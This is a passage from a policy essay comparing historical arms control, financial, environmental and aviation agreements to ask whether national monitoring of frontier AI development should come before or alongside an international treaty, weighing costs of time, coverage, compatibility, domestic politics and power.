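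The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, and substitutes were available by then, but there were no binding international limits until the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The main changes between 1985 and 1987 were the reports of an ozone hole over Antarctica and a shift in industry's position. These probably did more to bring about the Protocol than the 1978 ban did, though the ban may have led producers to expect further rules and prepare for them.

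### What carries over to frontier AI

The four agreements differ in how much they owed to earlier national work.

| Field | Early national capacity | Agreement | What the agreement reused | Did the capacity help cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear tests | Adequate detection by the late 1960s | 1996 | A trial network, software and trained staff | Little sign of it, though it helped the negotiators |
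| Bank capital | British risk weights from 1980 | 1988 | The method of measurement | Probably |
| Money laundering | American cash reports from 1970 | 1989 | Reporting duties | Unclear |
| CFCs | American propellant ban of 1978 | 1987 | Some experience with regulation and substitutes | Partly |

All four agreements drew on something that at least one state had already tried, but states also needed a separate reason to act in each case, such as complaints from banks or a hole in the ozone layer. National capacity did not always come first, because international efforts also helped build it. The failed test-ban talks led to funding for better seismology, and FATF pushed states to pass laws they lacked. All four cases ended in an agreement, but states have presumably learned to monitor many things they never agreed to limit, so these cases cannot show how often national capacity leads to a treaty.

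The nuclear case is the only one of the four that centred on rivals. The Basel accord and FATF began among friendly governments, and many of the countries that negotiated over CFCs were allies. American seismologists could also pick up signals from Soviet explosions across the border without Moscow's cooperation, an advantage that AI inspectors lack.

Detecting nuclear tests also became easier with time, because instruments improved enormously while a five-kiloton explosion shook the ground as hard in 1990 as in 1960. In AI, by contrast, the compute needed for a given ability is falling, and MIRI estimates that better algorithms cut it by a factor of three each year. If that continued for seven years, the time between the first two trials of the Group of Scientific Experts, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 2,200. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train at the start would then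 take about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in roughly two weeks. If monitors worked at the Group's pace, developers could reach the same ability with much smaller training runs by the time there was a good system for detecting the large ones.

The nuclear case is also less useful because governments carried out the nuclear tests, whereas companies do most frontier AI work. Banking and CFCs are closer comparisons. In 1978 the EPA could name the five American producers of bulk CFCs, and only a few companies train frontier models. But regulators could measure CFCs in tonnes and bank capital in dollars, and they had legal power over the companies that held the figures. CAISI and its British counterpart could agree on a common test in three months, as the bank regulators did on capital, but neither could require a company to take it.

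Of these precedents, the Group of Scientific Experts would be the easiest for governments to copy. It needed no treaty, used equipment that states already owned, and brought American and Soviet experts together while their governments were still testing nuclear weapons. The present network of AI institutes runs joint tests but does not include China. A similar group for AI would need something real to practise on that gives away no secrets, as earthquakes did for the original group. It could practise testing on models with public weights, and data centre checks on ordinary scientific computing. It would also need to work much faster than the original, which took eight years to reach its first large trial.

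## Technologies where the agreement came first or failed

Governments sometimes sign an agreement before most of them can monitor what it covers. They did so with civilian nuclear material, aviation and chemical weapons, then spent decades building national monitoring systems. They also banned biological weapons but never added verification. These cases test the claim that national monitoring has to come first, because if it were true, none of these agreements should have worked.

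### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 a panel chaired by David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist, designed an international system for controlling atomic energy. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that the panel wanted an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly on most major nuclear activities. The system would rely more on ownership than on inspection. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the panel thought that a body that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new threats. The same worry about expertise recurs in the AI debate, but the panel proposed putting the experts in the international body.

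Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added a major provision that violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and only afterwards consider how to check compliance. The United States was sending its soldiers home and feared the Soviet army in Europe, so it would not give up its bombs without controls. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, insisted on keeping its veto.

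The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. (The Department of Energy gives the date as 31 December, the day the newspaper printed the story.) Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result a tribute to the plan's fairness. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949.

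National monitoring would almost certainly not have saved the Baruch Plan. A Soviet diplomat privately told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that the Soviet Union would refuse inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. The plan's failure is therefore good evidence about rivalry but weak evidence about whether national monitoring or a treaty should come first.

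### The duty to keep national accounts

The next attempt was much more modest. The IAEA's statute took effect on 29 July 1957, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The statute required the agency to ensure, as far as it could, that its own assistance did not serve a military purpose. A country that built a reactor entirely by itself did not have to accept the agency's inspections.

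That changed with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970. It required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) set out what their safeguards agreements should contain, including a duty on each state to keep a national system to account for and control that material. Iran took on this duty in Article 7 of its agreement with the IAEA, which came into force on 15 May 1974.

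The IAEA's mid-1970s article *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material* explains that national organisations would, as far as possible, provide the basis for international safeguards. But some governments had promised to build a national system before the agency had finished explaining what it had to contain. Experts met in Tokyo in November 1973 to discuss the requirements, and a second group was due to continue the work in 1975. Other governments had a head start, especially the members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which already had a joint system.

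Safeguards therefore combine both orders. An international agreement created the duty, but national authorities do most of the daily counting of nuclear material. Building national capacity has also been slow, and it continues more than 50 years after the model agreement. The IAEA only recently completed the first regular cycle of COMPASS, its programme to help states improve their capacity, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

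### How inspectors check a national account

A state first divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", and operators measure everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time they also count what is actually there. If B is the amount at the beginning, R the amount received, S the amount shipped out and E the amount found at the end, the material unaccounted for is

B + R − S − E.

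Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If the staff find 504 kg, 6 kg are unaccounted for.

That could be theft or measurement error. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 1% of the plutonium that passes through, it is 10 kg a year. According to the IAEA article, the smallest loss a national system can aim to detect is twice the measurement error, which here is 20 kg. A bomb needs up to 8 kg, so a thief could take enough for two bombs and the loss would still be below that limit.

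The article proposes counting more often or using smaller areas. With monthly counts, about 83 kg would pass through between counts, and the smallest detectable loss would fall to roughly 1.7 kg. A thief who took slightly less than that each month would need five months to collect 8 kg, which gives other checks time to work.

The agency's inspectors then check the account by comparing the operator's records with the state's reports and measuring randomly chosen items with their own equipment. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Xinhua reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept almost 1,400 cameras running.

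The Tokyo experts concluded that a national system guards against diversion by operators, individuals or groups inside the country. The agency must also consider that the government itself might be cheating, so it cannot hand its responsibility for detecting diversion to the national system, however good that system is.

A good national system earns a state lighter inspection. In most countries, officials only checked that operators could account for their material. In a few, they continuously verified the accounts, much as the agency does. In those countries, the agency could count stocks less often and raise the minimum loss it had to detect. If the national checks got worse, it could return to full inspection. An AI agreement could offer the same bargain, with fewer foreign visits for a government that inspects its own data centres well. That would give governments a reason to keep improving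 their national systems after signing.

Checking a state's accounts of its nuclear material does not reveal material it never declared. The IAEA says it focused mainly on declared material until the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which Iraq had pursued despite having a safeguards agreement. In 1997 the agency introduced an "additional protocol", which gives inspectors more information and wider access. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had the protocol, according to the IAEA.

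Even with wider access, certainty is hard to reach. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, the European Union noted that for 2025 the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states and was still evaluating another 63. The agency could therefore give its strongest assurance for just over half of these states.

Iran shows how much nuclear monitoring still depends on consent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lost access to them. A year later it could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*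 (2026). The last known stock included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. Iran was still legally bound to keep accounts of its nuclear material, but the inspectors could not verify them.

### Whether the nuclear model fits AI

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why the nuclear regime is a poor model for governing AI. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It needs no input like plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few countries can keep from everyone else. And its strategic value rises gradually, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. The commentary describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else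 can get. Smugglers already move AI chips, and Chinese companies may eventually make chips that are just as good.

This is a strong case against trying to keep AI away from most countries, but a weaker one against accounting, because inspectors can count chips even if every country is free to own them. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, agree with Belfield that AI has a physical side that governments can monitor. They add that the IAEA already deals with a wide range of uses of nuclear technology, including medicine and farming.

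The commentary's point about better algorithms is harder to answer. The IAEA has been able to keep roughly the same threshold because a bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1970. An AI agency could copy the IAEA's bookkeeping, but it would have to lower its limit on training compute as algorithms improve.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through 24 of the IAEA's tools one at a time instead of arguing about the whole institution. The easiest to copy is a database of public information. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry for the countries they follow. Researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, since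 they already publish reports on their models.

Krawec gives compulsory lists of each data centre's hardware a low rating because they would need a central body with the power to demand them. That seems too pessimistic, since under nuclear safeguards each state collects the figures under its own law and passes them on. A national regulator could require hardware lists from domestic companies now, and an international body could check them later.

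Backovsky and Bryson think the IAEA's mix of technical skill and independence is the best thing to copy. In 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the American case for war by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no banned weapons in Iraq. But the IAEA opened 12 years after the first atomic bombs, and Backovsky and Bryson accept that AI needs a control system sooner than that.

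### Aviation: eighty years from convention to audits

AI Frontiers recommends civil aviation as a better model. International aviation rules began with the Paris convention of October 1919, when passenger flights were just starting. An aircraft flying abroad needed a certificate of airworthiness from its home country, and other members had to accept it. A few governments, such as Britain's, already had their own rules. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and had no federal law on aviation safety until 1926.

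In December 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago convention, which led to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Each member had to accept another's certificates if the standards behind them met the international minimum, but ICAO had no routine way to check whether they did. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970.

Pressure to check countries' compliance came from the United States. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. The American aviation regulator then began to assess its foreign counterparts, and airlines from a country that failed could not add flights to the United States. ICAO started voluntary assessments in the mid-1990s and made audits compulsory for all members in 1999, 80 years after the Paris convention.

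Auditors ask hundreds of questions about a state's laws, inspectors and licensing, and the state's score is the share it satisfies. In the early 2020s the world average was a little under 70%. The score measures a government's ability to supervise airlines rather than safety itself. Flying had become much safer long before the audits began, and airlines and manufacturers have strong reasons of their own to avoid crashes. AI companies have less reason to prevent harms that fall mainly on other people, so decades of unchecked certificates would be riskier under an AI agreement.

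### Chemical weapons: inspectors before laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 members. Each must make the ban part of its own law and set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. Companies make many chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses, so the inspectors rely on governments to tell them which plants to visit.

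Many governments were late in carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress passed the American implementing law only in October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies did not begin until 2000. In 2003 members adopted an action plan because so few had done what they had promised. Only about a third then had laws covering all the main areas, and by around 2020 the share had risen only to about six in ten.

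The convention still achieved much of its purpose. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons that members had declared. Destroying these weapons depended on a handful of governments opening their own stores and plants, so it mattered little that dozens of others had no implementing law. Such laws matter more for catching private producers. Because frontier AI is mostly in private hands, a delay in passing them would do more harm to an AI agreement.

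The convention also deals with suspected cheating more forcefully than some plans for AI would. A member can request a challenge inspection, which can begin at 12 hours' notice and which the host has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it, as Wasil and colleagues explain. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an inspection would go ahead only if there were consensus for it. But no member of the chemical convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a powerful state would let the inspectors in.

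Governments with enough money and a firm deadline can build an inspection service quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and early in 1988 the American government created the On-Site Inspection Agency. It trained inspectors, organised their visits and escorted Soviet inspectors around American bases. Inspections began that July, about seven months after the signing. This is the best evidence here against finishing a national system before negotiating. However, American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since the 1960s, so the agency did not start from nothing.

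The later START treaties on long-range weapons used similar inspections, which depended on political relations rather than skill. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the latest treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could send inspectors to check.

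### Biological weapons and export controls without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no verification system. Since 1987, members have been expected to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. The convention's support unit has three full-time staff, who help with these reports but have no power to investigate them.

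The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then, in 1973, set up a secret programme called Biopreparat. Over its lifetime, the programme employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox in huge quantities. Western governments learned its scale from defectors, first Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and then Ken Alibek in 1992. Soviet national monitoring would not have helped, since the government itself was hiding the programme.

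Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections. From 1991 a group of experts called VEREX reviewed possible methods. A separate body, the Ad Hoc Group, negotiated a protocol from 1995, though Wasil and colleagues credit VEREX with it. The United States rejected the text in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts" in legitimate sites it had not declared. American officials also feared that inspectors would learn companies' secrets.

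These two objections are hard to satisfy together, as they are in AI inspection. The American government had expertise, which may even have made it more sceptical, because people who know a biotechnology plant well can think of many ways to hide something in one.

Export controls show that strong national systems are not enough to make an international agreement work. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, governments agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control. A country must have effective export controls before joining. But the arrangement has no inspectors, makes every decision by consensus and cannot expel a member. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used the consensus rule to block updates to the lists, and other governments have had to impose new controls outside the arrangement.

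### Climate: negotiated targets and national pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, which were meant to cut their combined emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008–2012. Like the nuclear agreements, it required each of these countries to build a national measurement system, with a deadline one year before the limits began. International teams of experts then reviewed the figures.

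Monitoring under the Kyoto Protocol worked reasonably well, but too few countries had to limit their emissions, and global emissions kept rising. The United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew, and developing countries, including China, had no targets. The 36 countries that took part to the end all complied, although nine had to buy credits from abroad to do so. The former communist countries met their targets easily because their industry had collapsed after 1990.

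Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each member country chooses its own target, updates it every five years and reports on its progress. Countries face no penalty for missing their targets. Nearly every state joined, though the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

Pledges under the Paris Agreement are still too weak to meet its goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments kept all their pledges, and by about 2.8°C under the policies then in place. Both figures are lower than the forecasts of ten years earlier, but cheaper solar power and batteries explain part of the improvement.

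Governments measured their own emissions under both Kyoto and Paris. The main difference is that they negotiated the limits under Kyoto, whereas each sets its own under Paris, which is often described as bottom-up. The shortfall under Paris is therefore a warning about letting each country choose its own limit on AI training, but much weaker evidence about letting each country do its own monitoring.

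### The cases side by side

The table also includes the four cases from the preceding section. "Rivals" means the main parties included states that saw each other as security threats.

| Case | First national capacity | Agreement | Working verification | Rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear tests | Good detection by the late 1960s | 1996 | Seismic network, from a trial begun in 1995 | Yes | Not in force, but testing has almost stopped |
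| Bank capital | British risk weights, 1980 | 1988 | National supervisors | No | Common minimum standard |
| Money laundering | American cash reports, 1970 | 1989 | Peer reviews from 1992 | Few at first | Laws spread widely |
| CFCs | American propellant ban, 1978 | 1987 | National production and trade reports | Some | Production almost ended |
| Baruch Plan | Weapons programmes, but no shared accounts | None | None | Yes | Failed |
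| Nuclear safeguards | Euratom and some national systems | 1957, widened in 1970 | Declared material from the 1970s, wider access from 1997 | Some | Mostly works, with serious failures in Iraq and Iran |
| Missiles | Satellites from the 1960s | 1987 and later | Inspections from 1988 | Yes | Worked for decades, then broke down |
| Chemical weapons | Few national laws | 1993, in force 1997 | Inspections from 1997 | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed, but Syria still used them |
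| Biological weapons | Little | 1972 | None | Yes | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Export controls | Required before joining | 1996 | None | Yes | Russia blocks updates |
| Aviation | A few states by 1919 | 1919 and 1944 | Compulsory audits from 1999 | Few at first | Common standards, uneven oversight |
| Kyoto | Emissions inventories in the 1990s | 1997 | Expert reviews | Few with targets | Members complied, but global emissions rose |
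| Paris | Inventories, weak in many poorer countries | 2015 | National reports with expert review | Yes | Pledges fall short |

In this group, national capacity was neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. States agreed to ban chemical weapons when few had the laws to carry out the ban. The Wassenaar Arrangement required all its members to have working controls, yet they still could not keep their lists up to date. Building capacity late usually caused delays. The missile treaty was an exception because only two governments, both rich, had to build an inspection service, and it covered a limited number of known sites.

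Thirteen cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. The OPCW copied much of its design from the IAEA, so the duty to create a national authority in both systems counts as roughly one piece of evidence. The first four cases and most of the later ones ended in an agreement, and the table leaves out talks that governments abandoned early. Including those talks could shift the findings in either direction.

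The dates in the second column also depend on judgement. Nuclear safeguards started nationally if we count Euratom's accounts as national capacity, but they started with a treaty if we go by the duty on every state. Aviation is similarly ambiguous, because only a few countries had rules in 1919.

Even with exact dates, it would be hard to separate the effect of capacity from that of political will, because the two often rise together. For example, the United States funded much of the improvement in seismology before the treaty because it was interested in a test ban.

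## What each order costs

Agreements have succeeded and failed in both orders, so governments cannot choose an order based on history alone. They also have to compare costs. A third option is to set up national systems while negotiating the agreement that will join them.

According to the International AI Safety Report, companies can move to avoid strict rules when states don't coordinate, and incompatible standards can make safety measures less effective. The report also notes that coordination requires states to give up some sovereignty and some freedom to experiment, and that negotiations can take a long time.

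| Cost | National first | Treaty first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Quick first steps, but the longest sequence overall | Few duties until enough states ratify | Shortest overall, if there are enough skilled people |
| Coverage | Gaps wherever a state does not act | Many members or strict rules, seldom both | Gaps at first, which the talks may close |
| Compatibility | Different thresholds and tests | One measure, possibly the wrong one | Shared units early, limits later |
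| Domestic politics | Capture by companies, or repeal by the next government | Signature without ratification or enforcement | Both risks, though one half can survive the other |
| Power | States that can already monitor set the methods | Founding members write the rules | Depends on who joins the early talks |

### Time

The length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with about every seven months earlier, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). In March 2024, one of the company's models could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, another could do tasks that take a person 12 hours.

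If a monitoring institution takes five years (60 months) to build, there would be 15 doublings in that time at the faster rate, or growth by a factor of 32,768. At the slower rate there would be between eight and nine doublings, or growth by a factor of about 380.

These figures illustrate a mismatch in speed and are not a forecast. Doubling a 12-hour task 15 times gives a task that would take a person nearly 200 working years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last or how to test a model on such a task.

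The mismatch is a drawback of any institution that takes five years to set up, whether national or international. The table expresses the length of some real processes in four-month doublings. Most of them happened long before AI was improving at this rate, so the last column only converts units of time.

| Process | Time | Four-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| American and British bank regulators agree on a common measure | About 3 months | Under 1 |
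| Missile inspections begin after the 1987 treaty | 7 months | About 2 |
| 19 countries agree on tariff cuts in 1947 | 8 months | 2 |
| EU AI Act, from the proposal in April 2021 to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 63 months | About 16 |
| 125 parties agree on tariff cuts in the Uruguay Round | 91 months | About 23 |
| Kyoto Protocol, from the start of talks to entry into force | 11 years | 33 |

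The trade and climate figures come from Cihon, Maas and Kemp's *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They compare one central institution with several scattered ones, rather than national-first with treaty-first building. Their evidence is still relevant to treaty-first plans because most would create a central body.

Negotiations seem to take much longer when more parties are involved. In 1947, 19 countries cut tariffs by 26% in eight months, while the 125 parties of the Uruguay Round took more than eleven times as long to cut them by 38%. An agreement between the United States and China alone might therefore be quick. But Cihon and colleagues also cite research that finds agreements on new technologies hard to reach when a few states have much more at stake than others, or when companies know much more than governments, and both conditions hold for frontier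 AI.

Recent history is discouraging too. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Of these, they counted 17 with independent verification from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. They think such treaties require rivals to feel vulnerable and also trust each other a little, a combination that has become rare.

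National systems can be just as slow. The EU needed more than five years to go from a proposal to enforcement powers, and Australia's bill will come at least half a year after the Medicare breach. An American president can impose a reporting duty in a day, but the next president can remove it just as quickly.

The parts of a monitoring system also go out of date at different speeds. A chip register, a right to enter data centres and a team of trained inspectors stay useful as models improve, while tests and thresholds have to be updated. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026) argues that governance is always catching up because institutions usually respond with a harder benchmark once models master the old one. A government can begin at once on the parts that last, but it needs a fast way to revise the rest.

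Building national systems first is slowest when governments wait to negotiate until those systems are finished. In the earlier example, this delay added two years, or six doublings. Defenders of this order can reply that a national system supplies information from its first year, while an unratified treaty usually supplies none. One exception is the test-ban network, which records data every day although its treaty has never taken effect.

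### Coverage

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a jurisdiction with weaker rules. Suppose state A makes companies report large training runs and state C does not. A company based in state A could rent 100,000 chips in state C and train its model there without reporting the run.

A's government can limit this by attaching the duty to something harder to move. It could cover every run by a company based in A, wherever the chips are, or every model sold in A, much as the EU does. To avoid the duty, a company would then have to move its headquarters or give up the market. Cooperation also reduces the risk that developers and cloud providers move to places with less oversight, according to *AI Governance Day*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

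Nobody knows how many companies would leave. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) observe that a company, unlike an army, can relocate to a laxer country. As possible signs of this, they mention that Meta withheld a model from the EU and that dozens of companies asked Brussels in 2025 to delay the AI Act. Neither is a case of relocation, and companies that lobby for a delay probably mean to stay. Companies also have much less reason to leave over a reporting duty than over a limit, because a report costs almost nothing compared with a large training run.

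States have a similar worry about limits. A government that restrains its own developers while a rival does not could lose its lead and gain little safety. MIRI, for example, estimates that a Chinese company might catch up within six months of an American pause. This worry is the most serious objection to starting nationally, because a state could monitor dangerous work closely and still not dare to stop it.

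The reply is that governments can monitor alone and leave the limits to an agreement, which answers the objection only if an agreement eventually comes. A treaty does not remove the fear by itself either, because verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", according to the essay in War on the Rocks.

Treaties also have a coverage problem, which Cihon and colleagues call the dilemma of breadth and depth. Strict rules keep some states from joining, but rules weak enough for every state to accept achieve little. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for example, left out most legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States left anyway, and the rules stayed weak for everyone.

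Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states go ahead without the others. They point to the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones. It began in 2007, after talks in a UN forum had stalled because any state could block them. The participating states agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. In the end, 111 states signed a ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

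Wan and colleagues argue that the ban has damaged the reputation of states that use these weapons, but reputational damage is a poor substitute for the information that monitoring provides. An AI treaty without the United States and China could set a standard, but its inspectors would have no access to most of the companies that train frontier models. National rules in those two countries would cover more frontier training than a treaty signed by every other country.

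### Compatibility

A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold and below California's. If each government records only whether a run is above its own threshold, the two records cannot be combined. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) warns of a similar problem with risk categories, where one jurisdiction may classify a system as low risk and another may classify the same system as high risk. Developers then pay for two assessments, and officials cannot tell which to believe.

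Such differences become harder to undo over time. Legislators write the threshold into other laws, companies build their reporting systems around it, and testers who change their questions can no longer compare new models with old ones. Each government also comes to trust its own method. By the time negotiators meet, a common standard may require all but one government to discard years of results.

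Governments could avoid much of this with little effort by recording quantities instead of categories. A regulator that knows a run took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can apply any threshold later, as long as others count operations the same way. The position paper proposes a technical layer of this sort, in which jurisdictions keep their own laws but describe AI risks in a shared, machine-readable form.

One precedent is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which ranks accidents by severity and drew on scales that France and Japan already used. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes it as a model and recommends that governments coordinate their national risk classifications through multilateral consultation. Governments can agree on such a scale without agreeing on what anyone may build.

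A treaty written early avoids rival measures, but it may lock in a bad one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so it was never technically in orbit. LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses this case to show how a rule fails when it relies on a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the drafters care about. The Soviet Union did not agree to a better-worded ban until 1979.

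Training compute is a proxy for dangerous ability that becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Models can also gain ability from extra computing while in use, which a limit on training compute does not cover.

National legislators make the same mistake. In 1992 the US Congress regulated home copying of music, expecting digital tape recorders to become common. The law's definition left out music stored on computer hard drives, and a US court later ruled that the law did not cover an early MP3 player. But that error affected only one country, and Congress could have corrected it alone.

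Correcting a treaty takes longer. Cihon and colleagues note that the Montreal Protocol encouraged a replacement for CFCs that turned out to be a potent greenhouse gas, and members did not agree to phase it down until almost three decades later. Negotiators can reduce the risk of such delays by planning for revision. The same protocol lets members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new text. Cihon and colleagues also suggest sunset clauses and regular renegotiation. An AI treaty that fixed the duty to report but left the threshold to a technical committee would be much less likely to preserve a bad measure, but it would also make the choice of committee members a political fight.

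### Domestic politics

Regulatory capture occurs when companies come to control their regulator. National AI regulators are unusually exposed to it because they need staff, models and data from a handful of developers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses an extreme version, in which developers pay licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield calls this idea "regulatory markets". Ball adapted it, and a nonprofit called Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters think private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency and that competition will discipline them. The obvious objection is that developers would be hiring their own referees.

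In China, the pressure may come from local government. Officials earn promotion partly through growth and investment, so they have a reason to protect a successful AI company in their province. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A Chinese register of data centres could have the same weakness if local officials compile it.

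An international body can also be captured. Cihon and colleagues note that a central institution gives lobbyists a single target, and they cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They add that scattered institutions may be no safer, because only rich companies and states can afford to send people to every meeting.

National systems also face reversal. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. This matters doubly for a bottom-up design, which needs several systems to be working at the same time. If each of two national systems has a 70% chance of surviving for ten years, and their fates are independent, the chance that both survive is only 49%. (The 70% is invented.)

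The comparable risk for a treaty is that states sign it and do nothing more. *Signed but Not Sealed* measures the "ratification gap", the share of signatories that have not ratified. Among the 128 agreements, the gap is 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The figures are a little out of date. The database lists 33 states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while current UN records list 25.

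Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues tested whether a treaty's design explains the gap and found no significant relationship. Treaties with more verification mechanisms even had slightly smaller gaps, which might mean that credible checks reassure states. But the database omits intrusive treaties that governments rejected before signing, such as the protocol on biological weapons, which the United States rejected in 2001. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether states would accept intrusive AI inspections in the first place.

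They attribute the gap mainly to domestic politics, based on earlier research and individual cases. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty. President Trump announced in 2019 that he would withdraw the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Senate had never approved. In China, delay comes from strategic calculation and bargaining between ministries. The longer a treaty waits, the more likely it is that a new government will have reversed the country's position. Companies also fall short of their commitments. One assessment of the voluntary AI commitments they made to the White House found average compliance of 53%.

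A treaty could still protect monitoring from a change of government, because repeal would break a promise to other states. The White House might have hesitated to interrupt British testing if a treaty had guaranteed it. That protection is modest for the United States, which has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Starting with national systems comes out somewhat ahead on this point, because even a failed system leaves trained people and records that a later government can use, while a treaty that nobody carried out leaves mainly a text.

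### Power

If only a few states can monitor frontier AI, they choose what to test, learn the companies' secrets and decide what counts as a violation. Other states have to trust their findings or have none. In 2026 the group that could monitor frontier AI was roughly the United States, China, Britain and the EU, and their abilities differed greatly.

Geography limits which countries can take part in monitoring based on hardware. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that governing AI through its hardware gives influence to the states that host it. A country without large data centres has nothing to register or inspect. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) find in *Voice and Access in AI* that most of Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia has little part in developing or governing AI.

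A team at a 2026 hackathon run by Apart Research, a group that organises AI safety research events, studied whether monitoring regimes tend to concentrate power. The team used the same 128 arms control agreements and coded each of them on three dimensions:

- access, the authority to see and inspect
- recourse, the ability to challenge a finding
- burden, the weight of reporting and compliance

Across the agreements, access and burden rose almost together, but recourse did not increase to match. Agreements between two states tended to combine inspection with heavy duties. Those among many states gave members more room to consult but weaker powers to inspect. The team concluded that a universal AI agency might give most countries a seat and a complaints procedure while the states with the most computing kept the real power. One team member called this a risk to watch for, not a settled prediction.

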